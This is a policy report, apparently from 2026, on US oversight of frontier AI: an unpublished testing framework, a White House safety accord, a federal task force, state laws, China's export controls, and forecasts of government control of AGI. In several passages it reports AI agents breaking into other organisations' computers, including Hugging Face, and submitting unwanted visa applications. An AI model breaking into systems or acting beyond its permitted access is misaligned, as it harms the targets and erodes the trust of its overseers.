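### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing scheme. They finished it around the beginning of August and discussed it with executives but did not publish it, so what outsiders know comes mostly from leaks. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. It would probably cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and Musk's company might not have to take part.

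American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are exempt. The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off Fable because the model ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented, but no one can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The exemption does less harm as long as the best open models remain less capable than the best closed ones.

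The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). In early November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would help people train models to pass it. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. A company selling encryption could look up the key length at which controls began, even if it didn't know how the government assessed the product, but AI developers have no equivalent threshold to look up.

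### Licensing or voluntary cooperation?

Adam Conner, who wrote the October analysis, had already argued in a piece for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, that the administration now in effect licenses frontier models. It sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can use a model. Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour companies in which his family has invested, or to give his own party better AI than its opponents before an election. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who wants light regulation, reached a similar conclusion about licensing. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

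The order itself supports the view that the system is voluntary, since it creates no duty to submit a model and no penalty for refusing. Sacks understood it to cover only big jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not every new version. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have used the order to require licensing, because it cited no existing statute that would allow this and Congress had not passed a new one. A developer that released a model without consulting anyone would break no law, unless officials had first sent it a letter like the one Anthropic received.

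Because of that exception, the scheme affects companies differently. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky even though the law allows it. "Licensing" is now the more accurate term for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since a prudent company in their position has to go through the review. The scheme may really be voluntary for Meta and for anyone who publishes open models.

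A licensing authority normally tells applicants what it requires, gives reasons when it refuses them and lets them appeal, but in June the government did none of this. It showed that it could stop one model within hours and delay another with a request, without having built either and possibly after very little testing. Two interventions in one month don't show whether it could keep examining every important release and pick out the dangerous ones, which would be harder. Nobody has shown publicly whether taking Fable offline prevented any harm. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a less dramatic part of the order, the instruction to build a benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous, is a better basis for regular oversight.

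### The White House accord

By September the administration faced a series of incidents in which companies' AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, as well as voters worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits. On 29 September Trump signed a short accord at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

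Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

- monitoring of what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

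Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). These omissions matter more than the list of controls, because an auditor whom the company picks, pays and can replace has much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic.

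The accord is still a change of policy. Officials had distrusted outside evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down, and Sacks had dismissed their work as "pseudoscience". Eastland also notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had already committed to using independent evaluators. The president was therefore asking little of several signatories, which were already using such evaluators or had promised to. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

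### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to deliver recommendations, so they would be due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

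Clayton has taken a firmer tone than the accord. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) quotes him as saying of AI agents that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His example was 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted through the State Department's website during testing. The task force is considering whether to make developers report such incidents. Under the charter described in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it would also examine the risks of too much regulation.

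People from both sides of the year's disputes are taking part in the task force. Hegseth is a member, and Emil Michael, who insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, is a vice-chair. Sacks, who helped stop the May order, is an outside participant. The presidential advisory council he leads will carry out the study of AI's risks, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, so he will supervise much of the evidence for whatever replaces that order. Democrats such as Lori Trahan object that a task force without authority from Congress can't provide a lasting policy.

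### Buying shares

A government can also gain influence over companies by owning part of them. In August 2025 the United States bought just under 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded but not yet paid out. Two weeks earlier, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters, so the deal gave the government a share of any profit but little formal control.

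In June 2026, Trump told reporters that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, and senior officials had reportedly held preliminary talks with companies about buying shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. At the valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn, half the company would be worth $625 billion, about 70 times what the government paid for its stake in Intel.

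Neither idea appears to have given the public a stake in a frontier developer by early December. Critics raised a commercial problem besides the usual arguments over nationalisation. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus predicted that foreigners would distrust an American AI company partly owned by Washington, much as Americans distrust the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. Foreign customers already had some reason to worry, because the June shutdown had cut them off from Fable.

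### Binding laws in three states

The federal government relied on letters, requests and promises, while California, New York and Illinois passed laws. The Paypers described the California and New York rules in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the audits that Illinois will require.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
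| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Have independent auditors examine the company every year from 2028 |

These laws are narrower than the federal government's actions in June because none requires developers to ask permission before releasing a model. But anyone can read them, and a company can sue if a state misapplies them. Illinois will require the kind of audit that the White House accord only recommends, and California already requires the incident reports that Clayton's task force is considering.

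Small penalties may limit a law's effect. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which Anthropic takes in roughly every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue. At the same rate, the European Union's maximum fine would cost Anthropic about $2 billion. A company might still obey New York's law to avoid bad publicity or trouble with investors.

Federal officials may also try to remove the state laws. An earlier order from Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March 2026 as possible targets, according to Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs help from Congress or the courts.

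### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers a simpler procedure for open-source exports.

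China's approach is almost the reverse of what Washington did in June. The US Commerce Department treated online access itself as an export, applied its rule to one company and explained little. The Chinese ministry published a general list in draft, so companies can see which activities are covered. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

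Since 2023, China's regulators have required companies to register many public chatbots before launch, with checks on political content as well as safety. Chinese developers therefore need official approval for much of what they offer at home, so China's clearer export rule does not mean that its government interferes less. The White House says it has no such approval power over American developers.

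## Forecasts of who will control advanced AI

The US government's June 2026 interventions are a poor guide to who will control much more capable systems in 2028 or 2030. Some forecasters have instead counted how often the government controlled earlier inventions, and others have pooled many people's guesses about the AI companies. A few older predictions can now be checked against what has happened.

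### How often has the US government controlled an invention?

A base rate is how often something happened in comparable past cases. A forecaster predicting whether a bill will pass Congress might start with the share of similar bills that passed, then raise the estimate if party leaders support this one. The base rate depends heavily on which past cases the forecaster counts as comparable.

Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of important inventions from 1886 to 2023, and another researcher used it to calculate a base rate for US government control of the first AGI. The list amounts to 27.5 cases and covers technologies with many uses, ambitious goals that scientists set for their field, and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Examples include the car, the laser and the first synthetic virus.

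In this study, "control" means that the US government could make at least half of the important decisions about developing and deploying the technology just before it first succeeded. A joint project with companies or allies counts if the government held half the decision-making power, but ordinary regulation does not. The government's actions in June 2026 would therefore not qualify as control, because officials stopped Anthropic from offering its models but did not direct how the company built them.

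| Inventions | Cases | Under US government control | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| During war or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| In peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| Costing the equivalent of $1 billion or more | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

There are fractions because several bodies sometimes shared an invention. The electronic computer, for example, counts as a third of a government-controlled case. "War or cold war" covers the two world wars and the rivalry with the Soviet Union. The study scales costs to the size of the economy, so an old project counts as expensive if the same share of today's output would be at least $1 billion.

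Frontier AI is expensive, so the author suggested giving each costly invention three times the weight of a cheaper one:

(3 × 3 + 4.7) ÷ (3 × 8 + 19.5) = 13.7 ÷ 43.5 = about 31%

The choice of three was a rough judgment, but even someone who ignored the cheaper inventions altogether would only reach 38 per cent.

There is a case for ignoring the cheap inventions, since nobody now expects to build a frontier model cheaply. But the author thinks governments controlled more of the costly inventions because few others could afford them and because much expensive research was for war. The first reason is much weaker for AI, because four companies are spending a share of the economy several times larger than Apollo's.

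The second reason depends on whether America's rivalry with China counts as a cold war. The author combined the wartime and peacetime rates with a forecast that AGI had a 56 per cent chance of arriving within ten years. The author estimated a 30 per cent chance of government control if ten years of cold war are followed by mostly peaceful ones, and 20 per cent if the ten years are peaceful. If AGI is certain to arrive within the ten years, those figures become 35 and 19 per cent.

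### Small numbers and disputed dates

Three out of eight costly inventions is very little evidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share under government control runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. Reclassifying just one of the three cases as outside government control would cut the rate to 25 per cent, almost the same as for cheaper inventions.

The overall figure is a little more precise. The nearest whole-number count, 8 out of 28, is compatible with true rates from about 13 to 49 per cent. But these ranges assume that the list is a random sample of important inventions, and it is not. The author acknowledged that it leaves out the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter.

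People can also disagree about when an invention happened. The aeroplane counts as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but one critic objected that American aircraft makers did during the Second World War. The critic also objected that the human genome counts as outside government control, although public agencies started the project and paid for much of it. Changing both entries would raise the overall rate from 28 to 35 per cent. Changing only the genome would raise the peacetime rate from 19 to 28 per cent, closing more than half of the gap with wartime.

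The author replied that nobody knows which stage of AGI's development will matter most, so a mixture of early and late dates is reasonable. That is fair, but the mixture leaves the forecast without a clear event to predict. For example, the state might play no part in building the first AGI, then take control two years later, once AGI was useful to the armed forces. A list based on who first built AGI would record this case as private, though the later takeover would matter more to most people.

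The other 72 per cent of cases include inventions from universities and other countries' governments, so the later study does not show that private wealth controls important inventions 72 per cent of the time. It does not calculate a separate rate for companies and investors. It also counts only control by the US government, whereas Anderson-Samways had included control by allied governments.

Contractors completed only about 22 per cent of the government-controlled inventions (6 per cent of the whole list), and government employees completed the rest. However, the author counted everyone on the Manhattan Project as a government employee, even though industrial companies built and ran its largest plants. Counting those companies' staff as contractors would raise the contractors' share. If the US government took control of AGI development, it would almost certainly need contractors, because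 nearly all the people who can train a frontier model work for companies.

The author found no clear decline in government control over time, even though the federal share of American research spending has fallen considerably. But the list includes so few inventions from each period that a large decline could easily go undetected.

### The investors who expected governments to pay

People who know a field may be able to improve on base rates. At a conference in Prague from 22 to 25 August 2018 (GoodAI, *How far we are from AGI?*, 2018), a panel of investors and technology executives said the money for AGI would have to come from governments, according to Futurism's *If We Ever Want Artificial General Intelligence, Governments Need To Invest*.

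Marian Gazdik of Startup Grind Europe said that "investors only fund something when they see the end of the tunnel," and thought that in AI the end was very far away. Venture capitalists wanted their money back, with a profit, in five to ten years. Another panellist thought the wait would be too long even for companies like Google and IBM. On this view, governments could wait longer, and start-ups could take over once public money had produced something promising. Some panellists also suggested that governments should let private managers, such as the panellists themselves, invest the public money.

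The panel was wrong about who would fund AI development. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI within a year, and by 2026 private investors were providing more than $100 billion in a single round. The panel had assumed that investors would have to wait for AGI to see a return. But language models were worth selling long before that, and shares in their developers rose in value even sooner, as the sale of FTX's Anthropic stake showed.

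Gazdik made a better prediction when he compared investors to sheep that wait for someone else to make the first big move. He expected a government to make that move, but a software company did. The panel's reasoning about patience also fits AI's earlier history quite well, since public grants kept neural network research going when investors saw nothing worth funding.

### Aschenbrenner's government project

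Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). He predicted a government AGI project in 2027 or 2028, but elsewhere in the same chapter he says it will be under way by "late 26/27/28". The forecast period has therefore only just begun, but he also described what would happen in the lead-up to the project.

| Prediction in *Situational Awareness* | Position in early December 2026 |
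|---|---|
| AI gives frightening demonstrations, such as hacking critical systems by itself | Partly true: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is not critical infrastructure |
| Washington becomes seriously worried around 2026 or 2027 | True: the president has signed a testing order and set up a task force |
| The government takes the helm | Partly true: officials have stopped or delayed some models |
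| The leading laboratories agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge | Not so far: they remain competitors |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | Not so far: companies and investors are paying |
| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of it |

Aschenbrenner predicted the politics well, but his prediction of a national AI project has so far been poor. He expected government authority over AI to come together with government funding and a single national laboratory. In 2026 the government gained some power to make decisions about models, but left companies to pay for and build them.

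Aschenbrenner might still be right. He expects governments to react late and then suddenly, as in March 2020, when Congress approved trillions of dollars within weeks of dismissing the danger from Covid. A theft of model weights or a lethal AI-assisted attack could have a similar effect. Without such a shock, Congress seems very unlikely to approve trillions of dollars for AI by the end of 2028. The House science committee approved $20 million a year for CAISI, and that bill has not become law.

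The wording also makes the prediction hard to score. Aschenbrenner says the project need not be literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If an ordinary defence contract were enough, OpenAI's agreement for classified work would nearly fulfil the prediction, but almost none of the project exists if it requires a merged laboratory under government direction. The second reading is fairer, because the merger and the secure site distinguish his forecast from ordinary software sales to the armed forces.

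### What company leaders expect

Sam Altman said that AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely, and added that he obviously didn't know, Futurism reported. He made the remark around the time of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when he was renegotiating OpenAI's own terms with the department. In the same period, he called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent" while answering questions from the public on X, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026).

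Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, warned that the industry risked nationalisation if it took white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. Elon Musk replied that this was a good point. Palantir sells software to the armed forces, so Karp had a commercial reason to urge cooperation with them.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was not a neutral forecaster either. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he had been privately suggesting a government ownership stake to officials well before Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of the largest companies' stock. In April, Altman had also outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the gains from AI. A minority stake could protect a company politically while leaving its managers in charge. Sanders' plan would give the public much more control because it includes voting rights and board seats.

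### Betting on a takeover

Forecasting sites combine many people's estimates of how likely an event is. On Kalshi, traders bet real money on contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 40 cents implies a 40 per cent chance, so a trader who thinks the chance is higher has a reason to buy. Manifold works similarly with play money, while Metaculus collects predictions without a market.

Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers AI projects as well as companies, and its deadline is the end of 2028. Kalshi's version has a deadline a year later and requires "operational control", according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company*. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030?* and its identically worded question about Anthropic both require "direct managerial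 authority", which can be incomplete but must be dominant.

| Site | What the government would control | Deadline | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 30% | April 2025 |
| Metaculus | Any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 |
| Kalshi | Any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 37% | March 2026 |
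| Manifold | Anthropic or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 23% | April 2026 |

These forecasts suggest that a government takeover is less likely than not but far from negligible. Their different deadlines don't fully explain why they disagree. If the yearly risk stayed constant, an extra year would raise Metaculus' 20 per cent only to about 25 per cent, well short of Kalshi's 37 per cent. The figure for OpenAI is also higher than Metaculus' figure for at least one company being taken over, even though that is at least as likely as a takeover of OpenAI in particular.

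Few people took part in these forecasts, and little money was at stake. The Metaculus question had 82 forecasters. Octagon AI recorded only 419 contracts traded on the Kalshi market by spring 2026. The Kalshi price fell from 43 to 34 cents on 16 April and returned to 43 two days later for no known reason. With so little trading, one or two people could have moved the price.

The forecasts are also not independent of Aschenbrenner's. Manifold's probability for OpenAI jumped 15 points when he published *Situational Awareness*, although the government had done nothing new that day. Traders may have been right to be persuaded by his argument, but their agreement is then little additional evidence for it.

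All four forecasts date from before the export controls of June 2026. The controls could shift an estimate in either direction, because they showed that officials were willing to act against a leading developer, but also that they could stop a model without running the company. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that further steps will depend on how each government sees the risks and on any sudden leap in what AI can do.

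The word "nationalisation" covers different outcomes. Some forecasting questions distinguish "hard" nationalisation, which can mean majority ownership by the federal government, from "soft" forms of control. The forecasts on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* were 40 per cent for the hard kind and 75 per cent for the soft kind at any frontier company. Only two people had answered, so the numbers are very weak evidence, but the gap between them is a good reason to read the definition before quoting a forecast.

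### What Americans want

Polls measure what people want, not what will happen, though an unpopular takeover would be harder to carry out. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 American adults in June 2026, while Anthropic's models were offline. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) dates the interviews to 18 and 19 June, but the summary gives 18 to 29 June.

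When asked who should have the final say in a dispute over AI safety, 49 per cent of respondents chose the US government and 15 per cent chose the companies. A much larger share (81 per cent, including large majorities of both parties) thought the government should have the specific power to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. But only 30 per cent trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge a model's safety, while 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more. More than half chose neither, so many people apparently want officials to have authority without being confident that they will use it well.

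The same poll asked about a law that would make AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. Verasight showed some respondents, chosen at random, a version that named Sanders. Support was 69 per cent without his name and 64 per cent with it, a gap that chance might explain. Among Republicans, support fell from 59 to 48 per cent when he was named. The proposal had been public for less than three weeks when interviewing began, and support for a new idea often falls once opponents explain its drawbacks.

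Owning shares is also different from running the companies. The writer Chance Phillips commissioned a poll of Democratic voters in September 2026 that asked about public ownership and operation of several industries. Far more respondents supported it for AI than opposed it, according to his article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). The poll did not measure support among Republicans or independents, whose votes such a law would probably need.

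Opinion has also moved against technology companies more generally. In a June 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 per cent of voters saw Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47 per cent saw big government as the greater threat, compared with 35 and 58 per cent in 2019. The shift makes government intervention easier to defend, although nearly half of voters still see government as the greater threat.

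An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, yet 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Slightly fewer than half said competing with China was that important, although Aschenbrenner's case for a government project depends largely on that rivalry.
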